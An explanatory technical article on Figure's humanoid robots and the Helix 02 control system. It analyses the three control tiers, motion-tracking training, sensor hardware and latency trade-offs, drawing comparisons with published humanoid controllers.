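Figure unveiled the Figure 03 on 9 October 2025 (TechRadar, *Figure 03 might be the home robot that changes everything*, 2025). Figure says the robot's cameras have twice the frame rate of the previous ones, a quarter of the delay and a 60% wider field of view, but it gave no absolute values. If the old delay was 100 ms, for example, a hand moving at 1 meter per second would have traveled 10 cm before its image arrived. With the new cameras, it would travel 2.5 cm.

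Each palm also has a camera. When the robot reaches into a cabinet, its arm can block the view from the head, but the palm camera still shows the object between the fingers.

Figure designed its own fingertip sensors because it found existing ones were not durable enough. Figure's sensors detect forces as small as three grams, or about 0.03 newtons. Holding a 60-gram egg between two fingertips requires each to press with about 60 grams of force if the coefficient of friction is 0.5. A drop in that pressure, or a sideways pull on the fingertip, can signal a slip before the egg visibly moves. Figure says Helix can use the sensors to recognize an impending slip. The fingertips are also softer, so they touch more of an object's surface.

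Touch also matters for the video project. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argued in September 2025 that visual data alone cannot teach a machine dexterity, according to TIME. Ordinary video does not record how hard a person grips a glass. The new fingertips let Figure collect this information from its robots, but they do not add it to recordings of people.

Figure installed these sensors before it had shown that Helix could use them. In January 2026, Figure described Helix 02 as its first demonstration of networks that depend on touch and palm cameras.

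The robot also has 9% less mass than the Figure 02, and its actuators can move twice as fast. The Decoder gives its weight as 60 kg and its maximum load as 20 kg. A 20 kg box held 40 cm in front of the robot's center of mass would move the combined center of mass forward by 10 cm, so the robot would have to lean back or move its feet to carry it. The robot can upload recordings wirelessly at 10 gigabits per second, or a terabyte in about 13 minutes, which speeds up the collection of training data.

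In September, a TIME reporter saw a Figure 03 load a dishwasher and clear a table, but it had trouble folding T-shirts. The Decoder noted that all the public demonstrations had come from Figure and that no independent benchmarks existed.

### Walking and handling at the end of 2025

With Project Go-Big, one network determined both where the robot should walk and what its hands should do. This could remove the need for a separate program to switch between walking and handling, but the legs still had their own controller below that network. *CHAMP* (2026) notes that this arrangement limits how directly the network in charge of the task can specify what the lower body does.

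Walking also makes the hands less steady, because the torso sways with each stride. *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) adds a third network that adjusts the arm controller's targets to keep the hand near a set height, which was 0.9 meters in one test. The network doesn't correct the hand's horizontal position, because holding that fixed in space would almost prevent the robot from walking.

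Figure's walking network had learned to swing the arms with each stride, but Helix needed them to carry things. Some rule must have determined which network controlled the arms at any moment, and Figure has not described it.

It is hard to tell which limitation caused the failures in the laundry demonstration. Twice in a row, Perrigo saw the robot drop a piece of clothing and fail to pick it up, and an engineer removed it with a litter-picker. Picking something up from the floor combines a deep crouch, a long reach and a shift in balance, so weak coordination between arms and legs could be to blame. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, told TIME that more data fixes almost all such mistakes. That may be true of a dropped towel, but no amount of data would let Helix press a pedal with a three-number velocity command. To press a pedal, System 1 had to set targets for the leg joints directly,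 and the controller below it had to follow them without letting the robot fall.

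## January 2026: System 0, the fast tier for balance and movement

System 0 (S0) converts the joint targets from System 1 (S1) into commands for the robot's motors and keeps the robot upright as it moves. Figure trained its March 2025 walking controller with separate rewards for speed, style and stability. Figure trained S0 to copy recordings of people and gave it control of the whole body.

### What System 0 receives and sends

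According to Figure, S0 is a neural network with 10 million parameters. Its inputs are the state of every joint and the motion of the robot's base, which usually means the pelvis. S0 needs the base motion to detect tipping, which the joint readings alone can miss. It outputs a command for each joint's actuator 1,000 times a second. Figure's list of inputs leaves out S1's joint targets, but S0 must receive those targets to follow them.

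Figure does not say whether an actuator command is a torque or a position, but the difference can be smaller than it sounds. In *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a network outputs joint positions, but the joints are so soft that these positions serve only to produce torques. For example, if a joint has a stiffness of 40 newton-meters per radian and needs 10 newton-meters to hold still under a load, the network sets a target 0.25 radians past the joint's current position.

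Figure also reports that S0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The company has not said what that code did, so the line count mostly measures how much software its engineers no longer have to maintain.

### Copying a human movement, step by step

The training method, motion tracking, comes from computer animation. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, used it to teach simulated characters backflips, cartwheels and kicks. Trackers for physical robots follow much the same steps:

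1. Software converts a recording of a person into joint angles for the robot, which is called motion retargeting. If the robot's legs are two-thirds as long as the person's, the same angles produce a step two-thirds as long.
2. The simulator places the robot in a pose taken from a random point in the clip.
3. The network receives the robot's sensor readings and the next pose or poses in the clip, and outputs commands. The simulator calculates how the robot moves.
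4. The robot earns a reward at every step for how closely it matches the clip.
5. The attempt ends early if the robot falls or, in many trackers, strays too far from the clip.
6. Training adjusts the network so that commands that led to more reward than expected become more likely. Then the next attempt begins.

The random starting point matters most for movements like a backflip. A robot that always starts on the ground must jump well before it can practice landing, and until it can land, it gets less reward for jumping than for standing still. Starting some attempts in midair lets it learn the landing first. Ending an attempt after a fall also avoids wasting training on robots struggling on the floor, which would otherwise make up most of the early data.

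Figure has not published S0's reward. Most trackers use the same kind of formula as the walking reward described earlier, with distance from the clip in place of an error in speed:

reward = exp(−error² / σ²)

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tracker from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives a full set of values. One reward term compares the positions of tracked parts across the body with those in the clip and has a σ of 30 cm. Another covers only the head, wrists and ankles, with a σ of 10 cm and twice the weight. The table shows the reward each term gives if every point it covers is off by the same distance.

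| Error | Whole body (maximum 1) | Head, wrists and ankles (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| 5 cm | 0.97 | 1.56 |
| 10 cm | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 20 cm | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The wide term guides the robot when the wrist is far from its target. At 20 cm, the narrow term is close to zero and barely rises if the wrist moves a little closer, so the network learns almost nothing from it. Within a few centimeters, the wide term is nearly at its maximum, so only the narrow term rewards more precision.

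Other terms reward matching the clip's orientations and speeds, for a total of 7 points per step. Penalties discourage jerky commands and unwanted contacts. Moving a single joint past its limit subtracts 10 points, so straining a joint to match a pose never raises the net score.

### From one backflip to 611 hours of movement

The early trackers needed a lot of training to learn a few skills. Peng and colleagues needed 72 million steps, or about 28 days of simulated time at 30 steps a second, to train one 1.75-second backflip. They mostly trained a separate network for each clip, and warned that a single network could fail to learn any skill well as the number of skills grew. All of their characters were simulated.

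Liao and colleagues brought the method to a physical Unitree G1, using recordings about three minutes long. These recordings mix easy walking with hard stunts, so practicing every part equally wastes time on the walking. The researchers divided each recording into one-second pieces and started more attempts from the pieces where the robot had been failing. The networks then learned three long recordings within 10,000 rounds of training, whereas training without this change was still stuck on a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balancing move after 30,000. The physical robot performed two cartwheels in a row and a jump with a full turn.

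Luo and colleagues then trained one network on 611 hours of movement. They used 128 GPUs for a week, each simulating 4,096 robots. In simulation, the network completed 99.6% of movements of kinds it had not been trained on. On a physical G1, it completed 123 of 124 test movements.

The same researchers found that increasing the network from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters raised success on unfamiliar movements from 98.0% to 99.6%, cutting failures by four-fifths. The average position error fell by only 14%, from 27.7 to 23.8 mm. S0, with 10 million parameters, is well within the range they tested, so its small size is no reason to doubt that it can perform a wide range of movements.

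| | SONIC | System 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 42 million | 10 million |
| Human movement | 611 hours | Over 1,000 hours |
| Robots simulated at once | 524,288 | Over 200,000 |
| New commands per second | 50 | 1,000 |
| Published success rate on unfamiliar movements | 99.6% | None |

If 200,000 simulated robots run at normal speed, they collect 23 years of practice in an hour, enough to go through 1,000 hours of recordings 200 times. At 50 frames a second, those recordings contain 180 million frames, while *Humanoid-GPT* (2026) describes a tracker trained on 2 billion frames.

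According to that paper, more data does not automatically help a tracker generalize, and the mix of movements also matters. Fewer than 5% of SONIC's training clips are classed as object handling, while 16% are combat moves such as sword fighting. A household robot would probably benefit from a different mix. Figure has not said what movements its recordings contain or whether they come from motion capture or video. Video is easier to collect in bulk, and the *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tracker trained on data derived largely from it.

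### Why one objective can cover walking, turning and crouching

Without recordings, engineers have to define each behavior with its own reward. A reward for matching a walking speed, for example, does not teach a robot to crouch. When engineers add a behavior, they also have to balance the weights of its reward terms against the existing ones.

With tracking, the same reward formula applies to every clip. The robot gets more reward for lowering its pelvis when the clip shows a person crouching, and for turning when the clip shows a turn. Balance needs little reward of its own, because a fall moves the whole body away from the motion in the clip and ends the attempt.

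The method also covers combinations of behaviors. A clip of a person walking with a tray includes the still arms as well as the moving legs. A whole-body tracker doesn't need the separate rule for arm control that Figure's earlier walking controller needed, because the arm targets already specify whether the arms should swing.

Luo and colleagues attribute SONIC's gains from scale to this approach, because every frame gives the network an exact pose to aim for. They compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a controller trained specifically for walking. At commanded speeds from 0 to 5 meters per second, SONIC stayed up in 197 of 200 simulated runs and OpenHomie in 86. This somewhat overstates SONIC's advantage at walking speeds, because OpenHomie's falls were concentrated above about 2 meters per second, a slow jog. In another test, limited to 2 meters per second, the best version of OpenHomie stayed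 up in 95% of runs. A robot in a kitchen only has to walk slowly, so the case for tracking there depends more on the body's other movements.

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a whole-body controller without any explicit tracking reward. A network converts each state of the robot into a vector, and the controller receives a vector as its goal. A user can request a pose by supplying its vector, or request a behavior by writing a reward. For a behavior, the system averages the vectors of many past states, weighted by the reward each would earn, so a reward for raised wrists gives a vector built from states in which the wrists were up. The researchers used 40 recordings, each several minutes long, to keep the movements humanlike.

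The resulting controller recovers from disturbances that none of the clips show. Researchers gave a G1 only the vector for standing with its arms out, then shoved it hard. The robot pulled in its arms, ran several steps, slowed down and opened its arms again. Lindahl (2025) reports in *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently* that the team had not trained it to do this. Figure calls S0 a "learned prior" over how people move while staying balanced, which suggests a similar aim, but it has published no push tests of S0.

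### A new command every millisecond

S0 differs most from these published trackers in speed. SONIC and BFM-Zero issue 50 new commands a second. SONIC's software sends commands to the motors 500 times a second, but it repeats each command about ten times.

A 10-million-parameter network can plausibly run at 1 kHz. SONIC's network is four times as large and takes 1 to 2 milliseconds per pass on a Jetson Orin, while BeyondMimic's takes less than a millisecond on the robot's ordinary processor. At two bytes per parameter, reading S0's weights 1,000 times a second requires 20 gigabytes a second. A Jetson Thor can move 270 gigabytes a second.

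The higher rate should help most when the robot touches something unexpectedly. A foot coming down at 0.5 meters per second travels 10 mm in the 20 milliseconds between commands at 50 Hz, but only 0.5 mm at 1 kHz. Between commands, the torque formula keeps correcting each joint separately, but only the network can respond to a bump under one foot by moving the other leg and the arms. Figure has not compared S0 with a slower version, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

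Training at 1 kHz is harder. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight, and SONIC multiplies them by 0.99 for each step of delay. At 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds away still counts for 37% of its value. At 1,000 steps a second, a reward only a tenth of a second away would count for that much, and most falls take longer than that. Keeping the two-second reward at 37% would require a factor of about 0.9995, and the training algorithm would then have to identify which of 2,000 commands, instead of 100, caused a stumble. Figure has not explained how it dealt with this.

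### Where tracking can fail

A tracker is least reliable on movements unlike those in its training data. SONIC failed at crawling like a zombie and sitting cross-legged, both of which involve long contact with the floor. Li and colleagues say that BFM-Zero's range also depends on its training movements. A household robot may have to kneel and reach under a bed, and S0's ability to do that probably depends on whether Figure's recordings include similar movements.

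Unexpected loads cause a different problem, because a recording shows positions but not forces. A person can hold a full box and an empty one in nearly the same pose, but the full box takes much more effort. When Li and colleagues bolted 4 kg to a G1's torso and had it stand on one leg, the robot lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They then searched for a better goal vector, without changing the network's weights, and the robot stood for over 15 seconds.

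Domain randomization can prepare a network for some of this. During SONIC's training, the simulator varied the floor's friction, shifted the center of mass of the robot's base by up to 7.5 cm forward or back, and repeatedly pushed the robot. Figure says it used "extensive domain randomization" for S0, but doesn't say whether it varied the weight in the robot's hands.

Some targets are impossible to reach or hold. If S1's target is a lean that puts the center of mass beyond the feet, a robot that matches it exactly will fall. S0 has to depart from the target in such cases, and a tracking reward can teach it to do so. Suppose exact tracking earns 1 point per step but ends in a fall after 100 steps, for a total of 100 points. A shallower lean that earns 0.8 points per step for 1,000 steps totals 800. When researchers gave BFM-Zero a pose that the robot could not reach, it settled into a natural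 pose close to the target. However, the hand may then stop short of the cup, and S1 has to find another way to reach it.

S0 also has to follow targets from another network, and those targets may not resemble any human movement. Liao and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of systems that pair a motion planner with a tracker. Luo and colleagues prepared SONIC for it by adding random errors of up to 0.1 radians per joint to the targets during training.

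They also found that the form of the targets matters. When a VLA controlled SONIC through compact codes that the tracker had learned, it succeeded in an average of 68% of trials across three tasks, compared with 27% when it output human body poses. On the hardest task, which included opening a trash can with a foot pedal and throwing in a soda can, it succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with codes and none with poses. S1 sends S0 joint targets, which are closer to poses than to codes. Joint targets can work well, as they did for the VLA in OpenHLM on a pedal task, but S1's targets probably have to be quite accurate.

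Finally, a tracker depends on a good estimate of the robot's own motion. BeyondMimic's occasional failures on hardware came from drift in this estimate, especially when the robot was getting up and touched the floor with body parts other than its hands and feet. S0 uses base motion as an input, so it could have the same weakness.

### Spring 2026: cameras for stairs and ramps

The first version of S0 had no camera input, so it still needed hand-tuned modes and an operator's help on stairs and ramps. Figure announced a version with cameras in its post on production, which eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* (2026) covered on 30 April. The color images from the head cameras first go through a stereo model, which estimates distance from the shift of an object between two views:

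distance = focal length × camera spacing / shift

With cameras 6 cm apart and a focal length of 600 pixels, the edge of a stair 1 meter away shifts by 36 pixels between the two images, and the next edge, at 1.2 meters, shifts by 30. The model combines distance estimates from such shifts into a 3D representation of the surroundings, which S0 receives along with the readings from the robot's body. At a walking speed of 0.5 meters per second, the robot has two seconds to prepare for a stair it detects 1 meter away.

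Figure does not say what form the representation takes. A simple option is a height map, a grid of ground heights around the robot. Peng and colleagues gave their simulated characters one in 2018, and the characters crossed stairs, gaps and a winding beam. The simulator provided exact heights, but a physical robot has to estimate them.

Figure trained the new S0 by reinforcement learning on thousands of randomized simulated terrains, then ran the same weights on physical robots without further training. This transfer is probably easier because S0 receives 3D shapes instead of raw images, so the simulator has to reproduce a staircase's shape accurately but not its color or lighting.

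It is less clear how stairs fit with motion tracking. A recording of a person on stairs matches only one stair height, and a simulator with a flat floor has no stair for the foot to land on. Luo and colleagues removed stair climbing from SONIC's data because their robot could not physically reproduce the recorded motions. To climb stairs of many heights, S0 must have learned to depart from its recordings or had a different reward for stair training. Figure says only that the gait stayed humanlike.

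S0's balance must still depend mainly on its body sensors, because images arrive much less often than it issues commands. At 30 frames a second, for example, S0 would issue about 33 commands per image. Objects can also block the cameras, as when the robot holds a laundry basket in front of them while climbing stairs. Figure reports no tests of such cases in its post. It says the gap between simulation and reality is "no longer the bottleneck" for this kind of movement, but doesn't give the number of climbs or falls.

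### August 2026: a ladder

In August, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, posted a video of a Figure 03 slowly climbing a short ladder and called the climb "fully autonomous". Figure published no success rate, test conditions or technical explanation, according to TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026).

Climbing a ladder requires more precision than climbing stairs, and the robot also has to grip with its hands and share its weight between its arms and legs. On the physical G1, SONIC's feet were an average of 5.4 cm from their targets, compared with 2.9 cm in simulation. A ladder rung is often only about 3 cm deep, so a robot with errors that large would often miss it. The Figure 03 must have placed its feet more accurately than the G1 did, or used its cameras or touch sensors to correct them.

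The video is limited evidence about S0 because the robot may not have been running it. TechRepublic reports that the robot used Helix and links the climb to S0's new camera input, but humanoid.guide's *Figure 03 demonstrates autonomous ladder climbing in video* notes that Figure did not disclose which control software the robot used. Figure may have trained a network specifically for ladders, as it trained one for its next stunt.

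### September 2026: jumps into molten steel

Figure wanted to destroy its retired Figure 02 robots without exposing their custom-built parts. Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) describes how the company had robots jump into a container of molten steel at a foundry in Imatra, Finland. The team had 24 hours and six melts, with 20 minutes in each before the steel formed a crust.

Figure trained a new model for these jumps. Like S0, it trained in simulation with human movements as a reference, in this case those of stunt artists. The robots practiced by jumping from the second floor of a building onto airbags.

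The jump mainly tests the takeoff, because a robot in the air can change its posture but not its path. A 4-meter drop lasts 0.9 seconds, so an error of 0.2 meters per second at takeoff moves the landing point by 18 cm. The robots did not have to land on their feet or stay balanced afterward, which are the harder parts of most jumps. Figure doesn't say how many robots jumped or whether any missed.

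The stunt shows that Figure can use this kind of training to teach a robot an unusual movement. But Figure trained a separate model for it, so it is weak evidence of the range of movements S0 can perform. Figure does not explain why it used a separate model. The Figure 02 is an older robot with different actuators, and S0's recordings may have included nothing like a leap from a second floor.

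## January 2026: Systems 1 and 2, and how a command passes through the tiers

In Helix 02, System 0 (S0) follows joint targets, so System 1 (S1) has to set a target for every joint, including those in the legs. S1 does this using cameras, touch sensors and the robot's sensing of its own body. System 2 (S2) still interprets images and language, but the goals it passes to S1 can now include walking.

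### System 1 takes over the legs

Figure says the new S1 takes input from head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and full-body proprioception. The February 2025 version received only images and the state of the upper body. S1 is still a transformer that receives latent vectors from S2, but it now sets targets for the legs, torso, head, arms, wrists and individual fingers.

S1 also now outputs joint targets. The first version gave only a pose for each wrist. An arm with seven joints can hold its hand in the same pose with the elbow high or low, so other software determined where the elbow went. With joint targets, S1 can keep the elbow close to the body while the robot carries a bowl through a doorway. It can also place a foot on a pedal or bend the knees to a particular depth, which a velocity command could not specify.

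Having S1 set joint targets for the legs makes its training data harder to get. Figure used videos of people to teach Helix to navigate, but ordinary video does not contain these joint targets, which depend on the robot's own body. Figure's announcement describes S0's training data but not S1's. Figure could have had operators control the whole robot remotely, or converted human movements into robot movements as it did for S0.

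The extra sensors also require more computation. When Figure gave the original Helix stereo vision, it merged the features from both cameras before turning them into tokens, so the transformer had no more tokens to process. That works for two cameras with nearly the same view, but a palm camera's view is very different, so its images probably need their own tokens. A standard transformer compares every token with every other. If the merged head view and the two palm views each yield 200 tokens, S1 has 600 tokens and makes 360,000 comparisons per layer, compared with 40,000 for the head view alone.

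Another humanoid system shows why S1 benefits from having its own cameras. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) paired a slow vision-language model (VLM) with a fast action network and tested three versions on 50 simulated tasks. When the fast network received visual information only from a frozen VLM, the robot succeeded in 55.0% of trials. Training the VLM on the robot data raised this to 62.6%. Freezing the VLM and giving the fast network its own image encoder raised it to 69.5%, because the network then had current images and had learned which details mattered for the tasks. The researchers did not test palm cameras or touch sensors, and Figure has not compared Helix 02 with and without them.

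### System 2 sets goals without planning footsteps

Figure's example goal for the earlier Helix is "Pick up the ketchup". Its examples for Helix 02 combine walking with handling objects: "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", "Carry the bowls to the counter" and "Go back to the top rack and pick up the cups". S2 passes these goals to S1 as latent vectors, without planning footsteps or specifying how the arms and legs should work together.

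From Figure's description, the dishwasher command should pass through the tiers roughly like this:

1. S2 processes the command and the current view of the kitchen, and outputs a latent goal.
2. S1 combines the goal with its sensor readings and sets joint targets that walk the robot toward the dishwasher.
3. S0 turns those targets into motor commands and adjusts them to keep the robot upright.
4. As the dishwasher gets closer in the images, S1's targets change from walking to reaching. When the fingers touch the handle, the fingertip sensors register the pressure and S1 closes the hand.
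5. The door resists the pull and tugs the robot forward. S0 detects the change in the body's motion and shifts the robot's posture to compensate, while S1 sets new targets for the arm and feet as the door opens.

S2's information would be too old for planning footsteps. If S2 runs at about 8 Hz, as it did in the first Helix, S1 works from a goal based on an image between 125 and 250 ms old. The Decoder gives the Figure 03's walking speed as 1.2 meters per second, so the robot walks 15 to 30 cm in that time. A footstep planned from the old image could miss by that much, but a goal such as "Carry the bowls to the counter" would still be right.

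Figure calls S2's output "a sequence of semantic latents", which could mean two things. S2 may output one vector per pass, as in the first Helix, with the sequence building up over time. In that case, S2 has to detect from the images that the robot has reached the dishwasher before its output can change from walking to opening. Or it may output several vectors at once, as a short plan. Something else would then have to determine when to move to the next vector. The first Helix's estimate of task completion could do this, but Figure does not say whether Helix 02 still has one.

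It is also unclear how much of the planning S2 does. The first Helix took sentences like Figure's examples as commands. Figure says S2 now sequences behaviors, which suggests that it could break "unload the dishwasher" into steps, but the announcement does not say whether a person supplied the individual steps.

Some goals also require memory. "Go back to the top rack" makes sense only if the robot has been there before, and a cup in a closed cabinet doesn't appear in any camera image. In June 2025, Figure described a package-sorting version of S1 that had a visual memory and a record of past states. Figure says Helix 02 keeps track of a task for minutes, but doesn't say which tier stores that information.

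### Rates and intervals

The table lists what Figure has published about each tier. Values in parentheses are for the first Helix and may not apply to Helix 02.

| Tier | Input | Output | Rate | Interval | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Images and language | Latent goals for S1 | Unpublished (7–9 Hz) | Unpublished (about 110–140 ms) | Unpublished (7 billion) |
| System 1 | Head and palm cameras, fingertip sensors, full-body proprioception, S2's goals | Joint targets for the whole body | 200 Hz | 5 ms | Unpublished (80 million) |
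| System 0 | State of every joint, motion of the robot's base, S1's targets | Actuator commands | 1,000 Hz | 1 ms | 10 million |

The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* and eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* (2026) both give 200 Hz for S1 and 1 kHz for S0, but neither gives a rate for S2. No tier has a published rate of 100 Hz (a 10 ms interval).

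S2 could be slower than it was in the first Helix if its VLM is larger, or faster if it runs on a newer chip. Wang and colleagues measured 193 ms per pass for a VLM with 8 billion parameters on a desktop graphics card. That is about 5 passes a second, which is slower than the first Helix's S2.

S1 sets targets 200 times a second, but it may process new sensor readings less often. In 2025, S1 output targets in batches called chunks. Figure has not said whether Helix 02 still does this or, if so, how long the chunks are. The robot's cameras also limit how often S1 can receive a new image. At 60 frames a second, for example, S1 would set three or four targets per image.

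### One second of walking with a bowl

In a hypothetical example based on these rates, a Figure 03 is carrying a bowl to a counter at 1.2 meters per second, and S2 runs at 8 Hz.

| Tier | Updates in one second | Distance walked between updates |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 8 goals | 15 cm |
| System 1 | 200 joint targets | 6 mm |
| System 0 | 1,000 actuator commands | 1.2 mm |

Here, one "joint target" means a full set of targets for the body. S1 sets 25 joint targets for each goal, and S0 issues five sets of motor commands for each of those. If the robot takes two steps a second, each step spans four goals, 100 joint targets and 500 sets of motor commands. The four goals may be almost identical, since the robot is still carrying the same bowl to the same counter, but the joint targets have to change throughout the step as one leg swings forward and the other supports the body.

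The goal changes if the user asks the robot to put the bowl in the sink instead. A request that arrives just after S2 has started a pass waits up to 125 ms for the next pass, which takes another 125 ms. The robot therefore walks up to 30 cm farther toward the counter before S1 receives the new goal. Speech recognition would add to this delay, and S1 then needs at least one more pass before the legs begin to turn.

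### If the bowl slips

S1 is the fastest tier that has the information needed to catch a slipping bowl. When the fingertip sensors detect the slip, S1 can set tighter finger targets so that the fingers press harder. S0 then turns the new targets into motor commands within about a millisecond.

S0 can respond earlier, but only to side effects of the slip. If the bowl's weight comes off the hand, the arm starts to rise, and S0 can bring it back toward its target. As Figure describes it, S0 receives no touch readings, so it cannot distinguish a slipping bowl from any other change in load.

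The table shows how far the bowl moves before a response begins. In free fall, the distance is half gravity's acceleration times the square of the time. The middle column is for a bowl that friction still supports by nine-tenths of its weight, so that it slides down with a tenth of gravity's acceleration.

| Delay | Free fall | Slow slide | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 0.1 mm | 0.01 mm | 6 mm |
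| 50 ms | 12 mm | 1.2 mm | 6 cm |
| 125 ms | 7.7 cm | 7.7 mm | 15 cm |
| 250 ms | 31 cm | 3.1 cm | 30 cm |

If S1 processes its touch readings every 5 ms, the bowl barely moves before the first new target, although computing the target and moving the fingers add to the delay. If S1 outputs chunks of 10 targets and finishes each chunk before using new readings, the wait can reach 50 ms, which is still short enough to catch a slowly sliding bowl. With chunks of 100 targets, the wait could reach half a second, longer than the 0.45 seconds a dropped bowl takes to fall 1 meter. Whether S1 can save the bowl therefore depends more on how often it replans than on its 200 Hz output rate.

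Dey and colleagues tested a similar reaction in simulation, using cameras instead of touch. A robot arm had to grasp a rolling object that the simulator knocked off course by up to 100 degrees. Faster reactions helped. A fast network with its own camera input, paired with a separate VLM, succeeded in 44.7% of trials, compared with 12.7% for a model that ran its VLM and action network in sequence.

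S2 matters once the bowl is out of reach, because it can change the goal from carrying the bowl to picking it up when its images show the bowl on the floor. A delay of a quarter of a second makes little difference to that decision.

### If a foot catches on a rug

S0 can respond to a bad step before the other tiers do. Suppose the robot's swinging foot catches on the edge of a rug. The joints of the caught leg fall behind their targets and the body begins to pitch forward. S0 receives both signals and can change the motor commands at the next millisecond, for example to bend the knee and free the foot. The January version of S0 has no camera input, so it can react to the resistance and the pitch but can't identify the rug.

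The robot's capture point gives a sense of how urgent this is. For a moving robot, it is the spot where a foot must land to bring the body to rest. In the simple pendulum model, its distance from the supporting foot is:

distance = (speed / ω) × e^(ωt)

Here t is the time since the body passed over the supporting foot. With ω at 3 per second, the value given earlier for a standing person, and a speed of 1.2 meters per second, the distance starts at 40 cm. It grows to 41 cm after 5 ms, 54 cm after 100 ms and 85 cm after 250 ms. The robot is 1.68 meters tall, according to The Decoder, so an 85 cm recovery step would be very long. The robot could fall if it waited for a new goal from S2.

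By the same numbers, the capture point moves less than a centimeter in the 5 ms between S1's commands, so S0 gains only a little over S1 by issuing commands every 1 ms. Its advantage is larger if S1 is partway through a chunk or needs tens of milliseconds to process its images. S0's higher rate also helps at the moment of contact, when forces on the foot change faster than the body tips.

S1 can then use information that S0 lacks. The head cameras may show the rug and the clear floor beyond it, so S1 can set targets for a higher, longer step and move the arms to keep the bowl level. S1 also receives the leg joint positions, which show how far S0 has departed from the planned step. Without them, S1 might keep setting targets for a step the robot is no longer taking.

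The later version of S0, which TechRepublic describes, could detect the rug with its stereo cameras and lift the foot over it in advance, if the bowl did not block the view.

### When System 2 is late

A late goal does not stop the robot. S1 probably keeps using the most recent vector from S2, as it did in Figure's first Helix, since it could not otherwise maintain 200 Hz. Other two-speed systems also reuse the slow part's output. *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* describes one whose slow part runs at 1 to 3 Hz and whose fast part runs at 25 to 30 Hz, so the fast part uses each output for roughly 8 to 30 passes.

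In the bowl example, suppose one S2 pass takes 250 ms instead of 125 ms. The image behind the current goal is then 375 ms old by the time a new goal arrives, and the robot has walked 45 cm since the camera took it. S1 still has current images, so it can steer around a chair that someone has just moved. The old goal causes trouble only if the task has changed or the vector contains details that go out of date, such as the distance to the counter.

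If S2 is late when the robot reaches the counter, S1 may have no goal for putting the bowl down, and the robot might stand still holding it. In a task with 20 goal changes, a half-second delay at each would add 10 seconds. S1 could also begin the wrong action if the old goal still seemed to fit the new scene.

Wang and colleagues also found that a fast network needs training to work with old goals. They compared three arrangements in a simulator that kept running while the networks computed. In the first, the robot waited for the VLM before each new chunk of actions. In the other two, the fast network kept acting on the VLM's last output. One of these used ordinary training, and the other trained the fast network on randomly delayed VLM input. The table gives success rates.

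| VLM parameters | Waits for the VLM | Does not wait, ordinary training | Does not wait, trained with delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 64.5% | 61.8% | 65.5% |
| 2 billion | 66.4% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| 4 billion | 63.6% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 62.7% | 62.7% | 65.9% |

Running the networks separately brought no improvement without the special training, even though the robot received new chunks two to five times as often. With the training, the success rate was the highest at every size. Each result comes from 250 trials, so chance could explain several of the smaller gaps, but the pattern is consistent. The tasks mostly involved stationary objects, and quick reactions should matter more when objects move.

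Training for longer delays can help even more. When Dey and colleagues extended their range of training delays from 40 to 80 steps, their model succeeded in 86.5% of trials with the VLM running once every two seconds, compared with 81.0% with no delay. They also gave the fast network the age of the VLM's output as an input, so it could learn to rely less on older information. Wang and colleagues did not, so their network had to learn this from the data alone. Figure has not said whether it trained Helix 02 for delays.

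### When System 1 is late

A late joint target from S1 is more dangerous than a late goal from S2. If S1 misses an update while the robot is standing at the counter, S0 can hold the last posture, but doing so in the middle of a step could tip the robot over because the last target may have one foot in the air. S0 would have to lower the foot without a target for that movement. S0's training on human movement may help, but Figure has published no test in which S1 stops or slows down.

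Chunks provide some protection when S1 runs late. If S1 has already output 20 targets, they cover the next 100 ms, and S0 can keep following them while S1 computes the next chunk. In the bowl example, the robot walks 12 cm in that time. Chunks also slow the robot's reaction to a slip or a stumble, so a good chunk length depends on how reliably S1 finishes on time.

Chunks that arrive at irregular times also have to line up with the robot's actual movement. If a new chunk arrives 42 ms after the previous one, the robot has used 8.4 targets at 5 ms each. Software that always rounds this up to 9 skips part of the movement, and the robot moves about 7% faster than S1's targets specify. Wang and colleagues instead kept track of the fraction and calculated positions between neighboring targets.

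They tested this on a physical humanoid that picked up groceries and household objects from a table. The robot succeeded in 23 of 24 trials, compared with 16 of 24 for a version that waited for the VLM and assumed a fixed interval between chunks. The researchers attribute the difference to the alignment of the chunks, but because the less successful version also waited for the VLM, the test does not show how much alignment alone contributed.

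Another way to prevent jumps is to give the fast network the actions the robot has already committed to, so that the new chunk continues from them. In simulated tasks, Dey and colleagues found that this raised the success rate from 31.9% to 37.5% and lowered a measure of jerkiness in the hand's movement from 456 to 296.

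## Whether the three tiers form one network

Figure calls Helix 02 "a single neural system" and says it connects every sensor to every actuator through "a single unified visuomotor neural network", meaning one that turns camera images into movement. Figure's March 2026 post *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* repeats the phrase "a single neural system". But Figure also describes three parts with different inputs and speeds, and it trained at least one of them separately.

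No single part connects all the sensors to the motors. System 1 (S1) receives camera images and touch readings but only sets joint targets. System 0 (S0) drives the motors, but its January version received neither images nor touch readings.

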